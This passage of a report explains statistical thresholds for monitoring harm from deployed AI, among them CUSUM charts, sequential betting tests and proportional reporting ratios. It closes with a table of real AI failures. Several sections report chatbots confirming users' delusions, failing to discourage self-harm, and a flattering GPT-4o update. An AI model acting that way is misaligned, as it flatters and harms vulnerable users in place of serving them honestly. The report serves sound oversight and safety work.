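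In the example below, the million-user operator's count is about 4% above the baseline of 700. No weekly count comes close to 779, but the sum passes 5 in the tenth week.

| Week | Flags | Standard deviations above baseline (z) | Sum (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 732 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 719 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 740 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 711 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 729 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 742 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
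| 7 | 724 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 734 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 718 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 737 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

With these settings, a CUSUM takes about 10 weeks on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the control chart. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 930 weeks. The control chart is quicker when the change is sudden and large, taking 2 weeks on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM. An operator can run both. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that, in escalator maintenance records, a CUSUM detected a small lasting change by the sixteenth observation, while a control chart never detected it.

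However, a CUSUM is more sensitive to an inaccurate baseline. If the baseline is half a standard deviation too low, the error cancels out the allowance, so ordinary fluctuations build up and cause a false alarm about once every 38 weeks.

The choice of h is a trade-off between false alarms and misses. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for checking whether clinical risk models perform equally well for different groups of patients, tested three limits on 48 data series, each with 40 time windows and a deliberate shift halfway through.

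| Alarm limit (standard deviations) | Shifts detected | Median delay (windows) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 | 11 |

Doubling the limit removed four-fifths of the false alarms and lost only three detections. At the lowest limit, all 59 false alarms came from 11 of the 48 series, so poor baselines in those series may have contributed.

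A CUSUM left running long enough will eventually give a false alarm. Some sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever giving one. They work like a bet against the baseline. Suppose the small operator wants to know whether its rate has doubled from 7 flags a week to 14. It starts with an imaginary $1. Each week it multiplies its money by the probability of that week's count if the rate has doubled, divided by the probability if it has not. If the baseline is correct, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often the operator looks. A week with 12 flags multiplies the money by 3.7. Three such weeks in a row turn $1 into $52, although none of them reaches the threshold of 15 flags.

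This test is slow to detect a problem in a system that has run well for a long time. A normal week with 7 flags reduces the money by almost nine-tenths, so after a good year it would take many bad weeks to reach $20. The CUSUM avoids this because its sum cannot fall below zero, so it is better suited to monitoring with no planned end, even though it has no lifetime cap on false alarms.

### How classifier errors hide a change

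The examples so far have treated the classifier's flags as accurate. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). It then flags 1,629 people, of whom 630 are real cases and 999 are not. If the real rate doubles, it flags 1,260 real cases and still about 999 others, so the total rises by only 39%, to 2,259.

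The million-user operator would still notice if the real rate doubled. The operator with 10,000 users would normally expect 16 flags a week and set its threshold at about 28. After the doubling, it would expect 23 flags, and its count would cross the threshold in only about one week in nine.

If the specificity slips from 99.9% to 99.8%, flags rise by 61%, more than they would if the real rate doubled. The operator can tell which has happened by having people review a random sample of flagged cases. In this example, 39% of flags are correct at first. That share rises to 56% if the real rate doubles and falls to 24% if the specificity slips, and a sample of 200 flags is enough to tell these apart. But reviewing flagged cases can't uncover the ones the classifier misses, which make up about one in 14,000 of the users it did not flag.

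Human reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether a model's reply to someone in distress was desirable, they agreed in 71% to 77% of cases. An operator that measures its classifier against a single reviewer's labels would count some differences of opinion as classifier errors.

Some operators use a second AI model to judge the first one's output, but the judge's behaviour may change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians audit a random sample of the judge's decisions. It proposes monitoring how often they disagree with the judge, using CUSUM charts and sequential tests. Crossing a threshold would prompt a review of both the judge and the clinical system, since either could be the cause.

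### Resetting the baseline after an update

A baseline may no longer apply after the operator updates the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats evidence about a system as expired once its model, data sources or tools change. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates patient care, sets a new baseline whenever the model, the policies or the care pathway changes. It measures this baseline in shadow mode, with the system running on real cases without affecting anyone's care. Shadow mode works less well for a chatbot, because nobody can observe how users would react to replies they never receive.

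An automatic reset can also hide a bad update, because the weeks after the update become the new normal even if the system got worse. The operator should compare the new version with the old one before any reset, for instance by giving the update to a random 10% of users first. At the million-user operator, that group would produce 70 flags in a normal week and have a threshold of about 95, so a 36% rise would cross it. A CUSUM could find smaller differences over several weeks. A frightening news story would not distort the comparison, because both groups are measured over the same week and it would affect them equally.

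An operator that updates its model every month but needs eight weeks of data for a baseline will never have a valid one. It can avoid this problem by keeping the old baseline until a comparison justifies a new one.

Baselines also depend on stored data. Luis and colleagues could analyse the AI's outputs at only one of their two trusts, because the monitoring platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days. To study trends over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. An operator could protect privacy and still keep a record of the rate by saving only weekly totals, but it could not recalculate the old totals if it later changed its definition of harm.

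### Results from clinical AI

Hospitals have some of the most detailed experience of monitoring deployed AI systems, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes their current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive. It warns that a failing model may already have done significant harm by the time clinicians notice.

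They propose a series of statistical tests, each with a stated risk of error. The first looks for a change in the data, such as an older group of patients or a new relationship between symptoms and disease. If it finds one, a second test checks whether the model's performance has fallen, and a further step identifies which patients the change affects most. For hospitals with many monitors, they point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false.

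The performance test can compare the model with its own record before deployment and raise an alarm if the drop exceeds a set margin, or it can compare the model with a fixed minimum standard. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the minimum accuracy is 85%. A fall from 92% to 88% exceeds the margin but still meets the minimum, while a fall from 86% to 84% is within the margin but no longer meets the minimum.

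Both forms need to compare the model's answers with correct diagnoses, which may arrive late or never. Dolin and colleagues also leave out language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next. Their methods would need further development to cover a chatbot.

Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. This figure is based on the public approval summaries of 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. The summaries for 62 of them included a prospective study for this purpose, but a manufacturer could monitor its product without mentioning it in the summary. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft FDA guidance from 2025 says manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release.

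According to more recent figures in an October 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024, but most of those hospitals had no continuous way to detect drift. *From model failure to system harm* describes a model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration whose performance declined. Its false positives increased over time, so a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct.

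Luis and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of CUSUM on medical AI, although they used old X-rays rather than following live use. At the trust with surviving data, they ran 898 X-rays through two commercial products and kept separate charts for each type of finding. The charts tested for a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report a finding, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex. Most findings were stable, but four charts gave signals. One product, for example, began to report mediastinal masses (growths in the middle of the chest) more often than expected.

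Some of those signals may be due to chance, as Luis and colleagues acknowledge. They set each chart to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm but did not correct for running many charts at once. Twenty findings, two products and two directions of change would make eighty charts, which would produce four false signals on average.

### Tolerance limits for ongoing harm

Thresholds based on change have a moral weakness as well as statistical ones, because they treat the existing rate of harm as normal. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people in each case, with some overlap between the groups. Critics can fairly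 object that a rule based on these baselines would not require OpenAI to do anything as long as the numbers stayed the same.

The objection is stronger if the baseline moves. Sidhu and colleagues recommended regular recalibration, but this can hide a slow deterioration. Suppose the million-user operator compares each week with the average of the previous 13, and the true rate grows by 0.5% a week. The rate would rise by 30% in a year, but each week's expected count would be only about 4% above the recent average, and crossing the threshold takes 11%.

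A tolerance limit addresses this because it does not depend on the past. It is a fixed rate of harm above which the operator must act, much like the minimum standard Dolin and colleagues describe. Gomez and colleagues drew the idea from banking, and British financial firms must already set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes extending these limits from outages to wrong answers. If a firm starts lending to a new kind of customer, its credit model may make worse and worse decisions while still answering every request on time. Shelby wants firms to define in advance "how bad is too bad" and to switch to a fallback at that point. He concedes that this is harder for a firm that uses another company's model, because the firm can't see inside the model and the version may change without notice.

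The limit should apply to the chatbot's bad replies, not to the number of distressed users. A limit on distressed users would penalise an operator for serving vulnerable people and give it a reason to turn them away.

OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standard by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. But it did not publish the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could take the failure rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 560,000 people had one such conversation a week, a 7% rate would mean about 39,000 failures a week, and a 0.7% rate about 3,900. OpenAI did publish failure rates on deliberately hard test cases, but it said these do not represent ordinary use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ChatGPT would meet any particular limit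 on its failure rate.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to a usable figure by analysing 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated each type of risk on a four-level scale from none to severe. In 0.076% of conversations, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider this figure a lower bound because users may never mention the consequences to the chatbot.

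The figures of 0.07% for ChatGPT and 0.076% for Claude are not comparable, because OpenAI counted users in distress, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the AI might do harm. Their classifier isn't precise enough for a strict limit. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier could meet that standard while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

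They also found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose sharply around June 2025. A threshold on change might well have led to an investigation, but the cause remains unclear. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. The mix of users who chose to rate conversations may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

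Changes in what people talk about could also have contributed. Software development made up about 40% of Claude conversations in the December sample and carried little risk. If 0.5% of coding conversations and 2% of all others were risky, a fall in coding from 40% to 30% of use would raise the overall rate by 11%, even though neither kind of conversation had become more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found that rates had also risen within the riskiest topics, so the mix of topics cannot explain the whole increase. A randomized comparison of the old and new models at release would have shown how much the models contributed.

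A tolerance limit can become too loose after a system improves. If an operator cuts its rate of bad replies by 65%, the rate could almost triple before reaching a limit set at the old level, so the operator could lose the whole improvement without having to act. Lowering the limit after each improvement would prevent this but would also give operators a reason to delay improvements.

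## Setting thresholds on reports from users and communities

A tolerance limit works only for a harm that the operator already measures. Users, doctors and community groups can report harms that nobody has thought to measure, but the number of reports depends on many things besides the amount of harm, so a threshold such as "100 complaints in a month" would be a poor guide to danger.

### Why a raw count misleads

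A count of AI incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The two hypothetical chatbots below differ in all three.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 1 million |
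| Users harmed each month | 1 in 100,000 (500 people) | 1 in 10,000 (100 people) |
| Share of those harmed who report it | 2% | 5% |
| Reports each month | 10 | 5 |

Chatbot A receives twice as many reports as chatbot B, although B is ten times as likely to harm any given user. If a television documentary prompts 10% of A's harmed users to report, the number of reports about A rises from 10 to 50 even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

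An easier route to the complaints office can have the same effect. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025 to nearly 3,500, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The office said AI chatbots were directing more people to it. Anyone relying on the raw count might have concluded that EU institutions were treating the public much worse.

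### The case for counting reports

Reports can reveal a harm before anyone has defined it. In 1959, a doctor named Sutherland described three newborns who had turned grey and died after injections of the antibiotic chloramphenicol, hoping others would publish similar observations. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of statistical methods in drug safety, recounts that another team confirmed the pattern the same year. Similarly, a chatbot operator that monitors only replies about suicide could miss that its chatbot was talking users out of taking their medication until patients or their doctors complained.

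People affected by a system also have a moral claim to be heard. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that individuals should be able to raise concerns about how a system treats them, and that they often can't tell whether a bad experience was unfair until they see it alongside other people's. For example, a thousand reports from rejected borrowers might show that a lender turns down one racial group more often than other groups with equally healthy finances.

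A regulator could give people a say without a numerical threshold by reading every complaint, but this becomes impractical as the numbers grow. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* recommends summary statistics when there are too many reports to examine individually. Unlike discretion, a fixed threshold also sets a point at which someone has to respond to complainants, but well-organised people will reach that point sooner than isolated ones.

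### Where people can report

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors, who mostly submit news articles, and on human editors, who decide what to include. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. If a few of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the database would record fewer incidents even if AI had become no safer.

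The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically and uses language models to classify it. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The monitor groups related articles only within a rolling four-day window, so an article about a lawsuit months after an injury may appear as a new incident.

People in the EU can now also complain directly to a regulator about some AI systems. The European Commission announced a complaints tool at the end of July 2026, just before it began enforcing parts of the AI Act on 2 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Affected individuals, consumers and public interest organisations may use it, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page says complainants may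 write in any official EU language, but must identify themselves, state where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail.

The tool covers only systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises itself. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A patient harmed by a hospital chatbot that runs on another company's model would normally have to complain to a national authority.

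The tool also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so a member of the public can't use it to allege that a developer failed to report a serious incident under Article 55. Complainants must claim that someone broke the Act, and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Some people will therefore be harmed but have no infringement to allege, so the number of complaints will not measure the amount of harm.

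Under the EU AI Act's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance, but no number of complaints obliges the authorities to act. A trigger threshold would have to come from the authorities' own procedures or a new law.

### Adjusting for exposure

The most direct way to correct a raw count is to divide it by exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Mengesha and colleagues start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure in two successive periods. Where possible they use an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. Otherwise they combine partial sources or ask experts, and they give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

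The two trends place each problem in one of four categories:

- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per use is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per use is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

The method was tested on conversations in which people in the US sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as a harmful event if the chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, such thoughts or acts.

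| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The database entries greatly exaggerate the rise. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, the researchers found only one individual case in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. They classified the trend as mitigating because exposure had grown faster than harm. In a simulation that allowed for uncertainty, 59% of runs gave that result, 32% were unclassifiable and 10% showed an escalating trend.

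However, the estimates of harm and exposure are not independent. The researchers estimated exposure by applying OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent to all the main chatbots over both years. They then estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the failure rates of OpenAI's models in the company's own tests, which fell from about 60% to 20% and then 8% during 2025. The apparent improvement is therefore based on OpenAI's deliberately hard test cases, and may not hold for ordinary conversations or for rival chatbots, whose share of users was growing.

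Even if the estimates are right, whether a threshold is crossed depends on what it measures. After the rate of harm fell from 60% to 33%, it would have exceeded a limit only if that limit was below 33%, but the extra 1.6 million harmful conversations might have pushed total harm over a limit. The rate is better for judging whether the product has become more dangerous, and the total is better for judging how many people need help. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a "mitigating" trend can coexist with large and growing harm.

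The method is also too slow to serve as an alarm. It compares whole periods, so it can't detect a surge that reverses within a single period. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not be classified, partly because attackers don't disclose their failed attempts.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug either, but they can check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple measure for this using the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected side effects.

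Applied to AI, the calculation might look like this:

| | Self-harm reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| All other models | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 2% divided by 0.5%, or 4. Self-harm makes up four times as large a share of the reports about Model X as of the reports about other models. The calculation does not use the number of users, and if people were more likely to complain about Model X in general, the ratio would stay the same as long as every kind of complaint rose by the same proportion.

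Evans and colleagues set three minimum conditions for a signal:

- at least three reports of the harm
- a ratio of at least 2
- a chi-squared value of at least 4

Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce if the two shares were really equal. At a value of 4, a departure at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Model X scores about 62, so it easily meets all three conditions. Another common rule requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above 1. For Model X, the interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.8.

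When Evans and colleagues applied their conditions to 15 newly marketed drugs with high levels of reporting, they found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably resulted from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. An AI regulator could not set aside known harms so easily, because AI products have no equivalent of the official product information that lists a drug's known side effects, and a known harm may still exceed its tolerance limit.

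A high ratio does not show that a product is dangerous. If every kind of harm from Model X doubled, its total reports might rise to 4,000 and its self-harm reports to 80, but the ratio would still be 4. A model that rarely causes other harm could have a high self-harm ratio just because it attracts few other complaints. The drug-safety review cites several comparisons that found only weak to moderate correlations between such ratios and risks measured in other studies. It also warns against using the ratios to rank drugs by safety.

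The ratio is therefore better suited to triggering a review than a pause. Reviewers would read the reports behind the signal, remove duplicates and look for other explanations. For a chatbot, they might check whether the conversations had something in common, such as being very long, and whether the users were already in crisis at the start.

### How unrelated reports hide a signal

Because the ratio compares shares, reports about other matters can change it. If the price of Model X rises and users send 4,000 complaints about billing, self-harm reports then make up 40 of 6,000, or 0.67%, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.33. Chi-squared falls to about 2, and the signal disappears even though the same 40 people have reported self-harm.

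An analyst can guard against this by repeating the calculation without the unrelated reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* did this for two cancer drugs, in case people reporting an infection had left out other side effects. For AI, a regulator could exclude complaints about price and service from the start, but would need agreed categories and someone to sort the reports into them.

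Reports about other products can also hide a signal. If a lawsuit against a rival prompts 500 new self-harm reports about its chatbot, the self-harm share of reports about other models rises from 0.5% to 2.9%. Model X's ratio drops to 0.68, so the model wrongly appears to perform better than average.

The effect can be large. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of bone death, many of which concerned a few heavily reported or litigated drugs. The median reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the proportional ratio, was 0.16 for 34 control drugs, when an unbiased figure would be about 1. Removing 383,790 reports about two of the main drug groups raised the median to 0.38, still far below 1.

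But that may be an unusually severe case. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, found that removing the product with the greatest masking effect revealed 974 signals in the EU's database. They nevertheless concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events that people seldom report. Masking could be more common in AI databases, because they are much smaller and a few products dominate the market.

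ChatGPT had roughly 60% of chatbot users by the end of 2025, so comparing a small rival with "all other models" would largely mean comparing it with ChatGPT. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* had a similar problem, because one drug, methylphenidate, accounted for 51.3% of the reports in its comparison pool. The researchers repeated their analysis with different comparison groups to see whether the results held. This is a sensible check, but it lets whoever runs the analysis choose among the results. A trigger threshold would therefore need to specify the comparison group in advance, with alternatives used only during the review.

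### Testing whether one group suffers more

A model that is safe for most people can still harm a small group. Dai and colleagues designed a method to find such groups as reports arrive. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, and it does not require knowing how many of the people harmed file reports.

For each group, the starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that its share of reports is no more than β times its share of users. The analyst chooses β, the degree of over-representation to look for. If people over 60 make up 10% of a service's users but 17.5% of those who report harm, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

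This could mean that older users suffer more harm, or only that they are readier to report it. The two factors multiply:

over-representation = relative risk × relative tendency to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The relative tendency to report is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the average number. If the analyst assumes that no group's tendency to report is more than 1.25 times the average, an over-representation of at least 1.75 implies a relative risk of at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4. Older users would then suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

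The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which the reports can't confirm. If older users were 1.75 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, they might face no extra risk.

### How the betting test works

Dai and colleagues tried three sequential tests and favoured one that works like the bet described earlier for an operator's own measurements, but with a separate $1 for each group and an update after every report:

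new amount = old amount × (1 + λ(x − βp))

Here p is the group's share of users, and x is 1 if the report comes from that group and 0 otherwise. The stake, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it as evidence accumulates. The analyst flags a group when its money reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of any false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% risk, the target is $290.

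For a group with 10% of users and β set at 1.5, the benchmark is 15% of reports. At the maximum stake, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and each other report multiplies it by 0.85. The bet is fair if exactly 15% of reports come from the group. If the group's share is 40%, the money reaches $290 after about 38 reports at the typical rate of growth. If the share is only 20%, reaching $290 takes about 630 reports even with the best fixed stake.

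The researchers first applied the test to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, a US database that combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2, and processed the reports in the order they arrived. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

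Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk, so the test found the right group, and it might have done so sooner than researchers did at the time. But the researchers who ran the test already knew the answer when they chose to look at myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' early case reports could have led an analyst at the time to make the same choice. When they shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of those orders.

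The second trial used data on 2019 US mortgage applications to three large lenders, and defined harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints database existed, so the researchers simulated who would complain, and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one simulation, applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report a refusal. In another, those with worse finances were more likely to, which meant that many reports were of refusals that did not count as harm.

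| β | Average reports needed when healthier applicants report more | True relative risk of flagged group | Average reports needed when less healthy applicants report more | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 | 718 | 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 1,688 | 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups that the test flagged first faced a higher risk, even when many reports were misleading, though the mathematics does not guarantee this. In the more favourable simulation, one group's tendency to report was 1.4 times the average, so an over-representation of 1.2 would not by itself have proved that the group faced extra risk.

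Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by up to 26. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low value, then testing higher ones on the same data, which their method allows without invalidating the result. A regulator could use the low value to start a review and the higher ones to judge how serious the disparity is.

### What the test needs from an AI operator

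The vaccine trial used official figures on who had been vaccinated, and the mortgage trial used records that lenders must disclose. A chatbot company may have no reliable figures on its users' age, race or disabilities. If it believes that teenagers make up 10% of its users when the true figure is 17.5%, and teenagers file 17.5% of the reports, they will look over-represented by a factor of 1.75 even though their share of reports matches their share of users.

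Each report must also identify the system and the relevant group. Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of notable accidents, such as the AI Incident Database, because their method needs many individual experiences of the same system. If two groups are equally over-represented in the reports, the test flags the larger one sooner, and it can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally.

Some of these problems disappear if the groups are versions of a model. Dai and colleagues suggest that a drug regulator could compare batches of a medicine in this way. An AI operator that gives an update to a random 10% of users knows who has it. If those users submit 30% of the harm reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 3. Even if the update's novelty makes them twice as likely to report a given harm, their relative risk is at least 1.5. The operator could attach the version number to each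 report automatically, without asking users for sensitive personal details.

### Missing reports

Most harm never reaches a public database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half the remaining cases were lost at each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect slow, widespread harms to be the least likely to reach it.

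Harms that are already common for other reasons are also easy to miss, because people are less likely to suspect the product. According to the drug-safety review, insurance claims and medical records could have revealed the link between the painkiller rofecoxib and heart attacks about four years before spontaneous reports did. Anxiety and debt caused by AI systems may be easy to miss for the same reason.

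An operator can increase reporting by putting a button beside each reply, and lawmakers can require professionals to report what they see, as they do with VAERS. Both measures bring in more trivial reports, which someone has to sort. They also make earlier report counts a poor baseline, since a jump in reports after the button appears is little evidence of more harm. A low reporting rate matters less for detecting change if it stays constant. If 2% of harmed users always report, doubling the number of harmed users still doubles the number of reports.

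Two overlapping lists can help estimate how many cases are missing. If one database has 100 incidents and another has 80, with 20 in common, the second contains a fifth of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, the true total is 400. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same news sources, so an incident in one is more likely to appear in the other, and the estimate would probably be too low.

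### Publicity surges

News coverage can prompt people to report harms they would otherwise have kept to themselves, which drug-safety researchers call the notoriety effect. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* also describes a ripple effect, in which reports about similar drugs rise too, and the Weber effect, in which reports increase just after a drug's launch and later decline. The proportional reporting ratio does little to correct for news coverage of one kind of harm. For example, a documentary about chatbots and suicide would raise self-harm reports much more than complaints about wrong answers.

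One remedy is to count incidents by when they happened instead of when people reported them. Suppose a chatbot normally receives 20 reports a month, and a documentary raises the figure to 120. If 95 of those reports concern events more than a month old, only 25 describe recent harm, and there is little sign of a sudden deterioration. But the operator must wait for late reports before recent counts are complete, and some people will misremember the date.

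Reports of older incidents that arrive after a news story may still be genuine, because publicity can help people recognise what happened to them. A regulator that discounts all of these reports will discard some of its best evidence. It could instead leave the older cases out of the monthly threshold and review them separately, though this would take more staff time during the surge.

### Coordinated false reports

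A few people can push a count across a threshold. If only 10 of Model X's 2,000 reports concerned self-harm, the same share as for other models, 11 invented reports would be enough to meet all three conditions set by Evans and colleagues. For a small model with 97 other reports, three would be enough. The betting test is vulnerable too, because its limit on false alarms does not hold if people coordinate their reports. Campaigners, competitors or disgruntled users could inflate a count this way, and an operator could do the opposite and hide a signal among irrelevant complaints.

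The EU's complaints tool requires names, which makes false reports harder to submit but may deter people who fear retaliation or do not want a government file about their mental health. A separate EU whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. A charity or clinic could verify a person's identity and withhold it from the regulator, but it would need money and staff to do this.

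Investigators can also ask for evidence, such as the chat itself, and check it against the operator's logs. This would expose many invented conversations, but it requires people to share private material and gives the operator some control over which reports count. Removing duplicates helps when the same text arrives many times, but is less effective when a language model has reworded the reports. According to the drug-safety review, no standard method finds every duplicate.

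The risk of false reports is another reason to respond first with a review instead of a pause. Eleven invented reports would then waste a few hours of staff time but could not shut down the service.

### Unequal access

Public databases favour well-resourced people who speak English and suffer sudden, dramatic harm. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Perhaps nobody there can afford to sue, and perhaps no journalist will write about it.

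The same inequality can make the test for harmed groups fail. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but is half as likely to report it, the two factors cancel out. Its over-representation is then 1, so the group looks no worse off than anyone else.

A regulator could give extra weight to reports from groups that under-report harm. If it believes a group reports half as often as average, it can count each of that group's reports twice. However, the weight is only as accurate as that estimate, and it doubles the effect of false reports as well as true ones.

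Community groups can collect reports from people who would not complain on their own, and translate or explain them where necessary. A threshold rule then needs a method for counting these reports. One submission from a charity about 60 clients should count for more than one person's complaint, but some of those clients may also have complained separately. Counting people instead of submissions prevents double counting only if the regulator can match identities, which conflicts with anonymity.

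Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies where harms are too private or widespread for individual reports. A random survey can reach people who would never file a complaint, though some will decline to answer. Surveys are expensive for rare harms because they need large samples. If one user in 10,000 has been seriously harmed, a survey of 10,000 users will find one case on average and has a 37% chance of finding none.

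## Which signals caught real failures

Published accounts of AI failures give some idea of which signals work in practice. In most of the cases below, people noticed something wrong before the operator's measurements showed it, but the operator often took weeks to work out what the complaints meant.

| Failure | Began | What came first | First correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | 27 April | 3 days |
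| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | User complaints | 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude Code set to think less | 4 March 2026 | User complaints | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | User complaints | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code told to be brief | 16 April 2026 | Wider tests, run because of earlier complaints | 20 April | 4 days |
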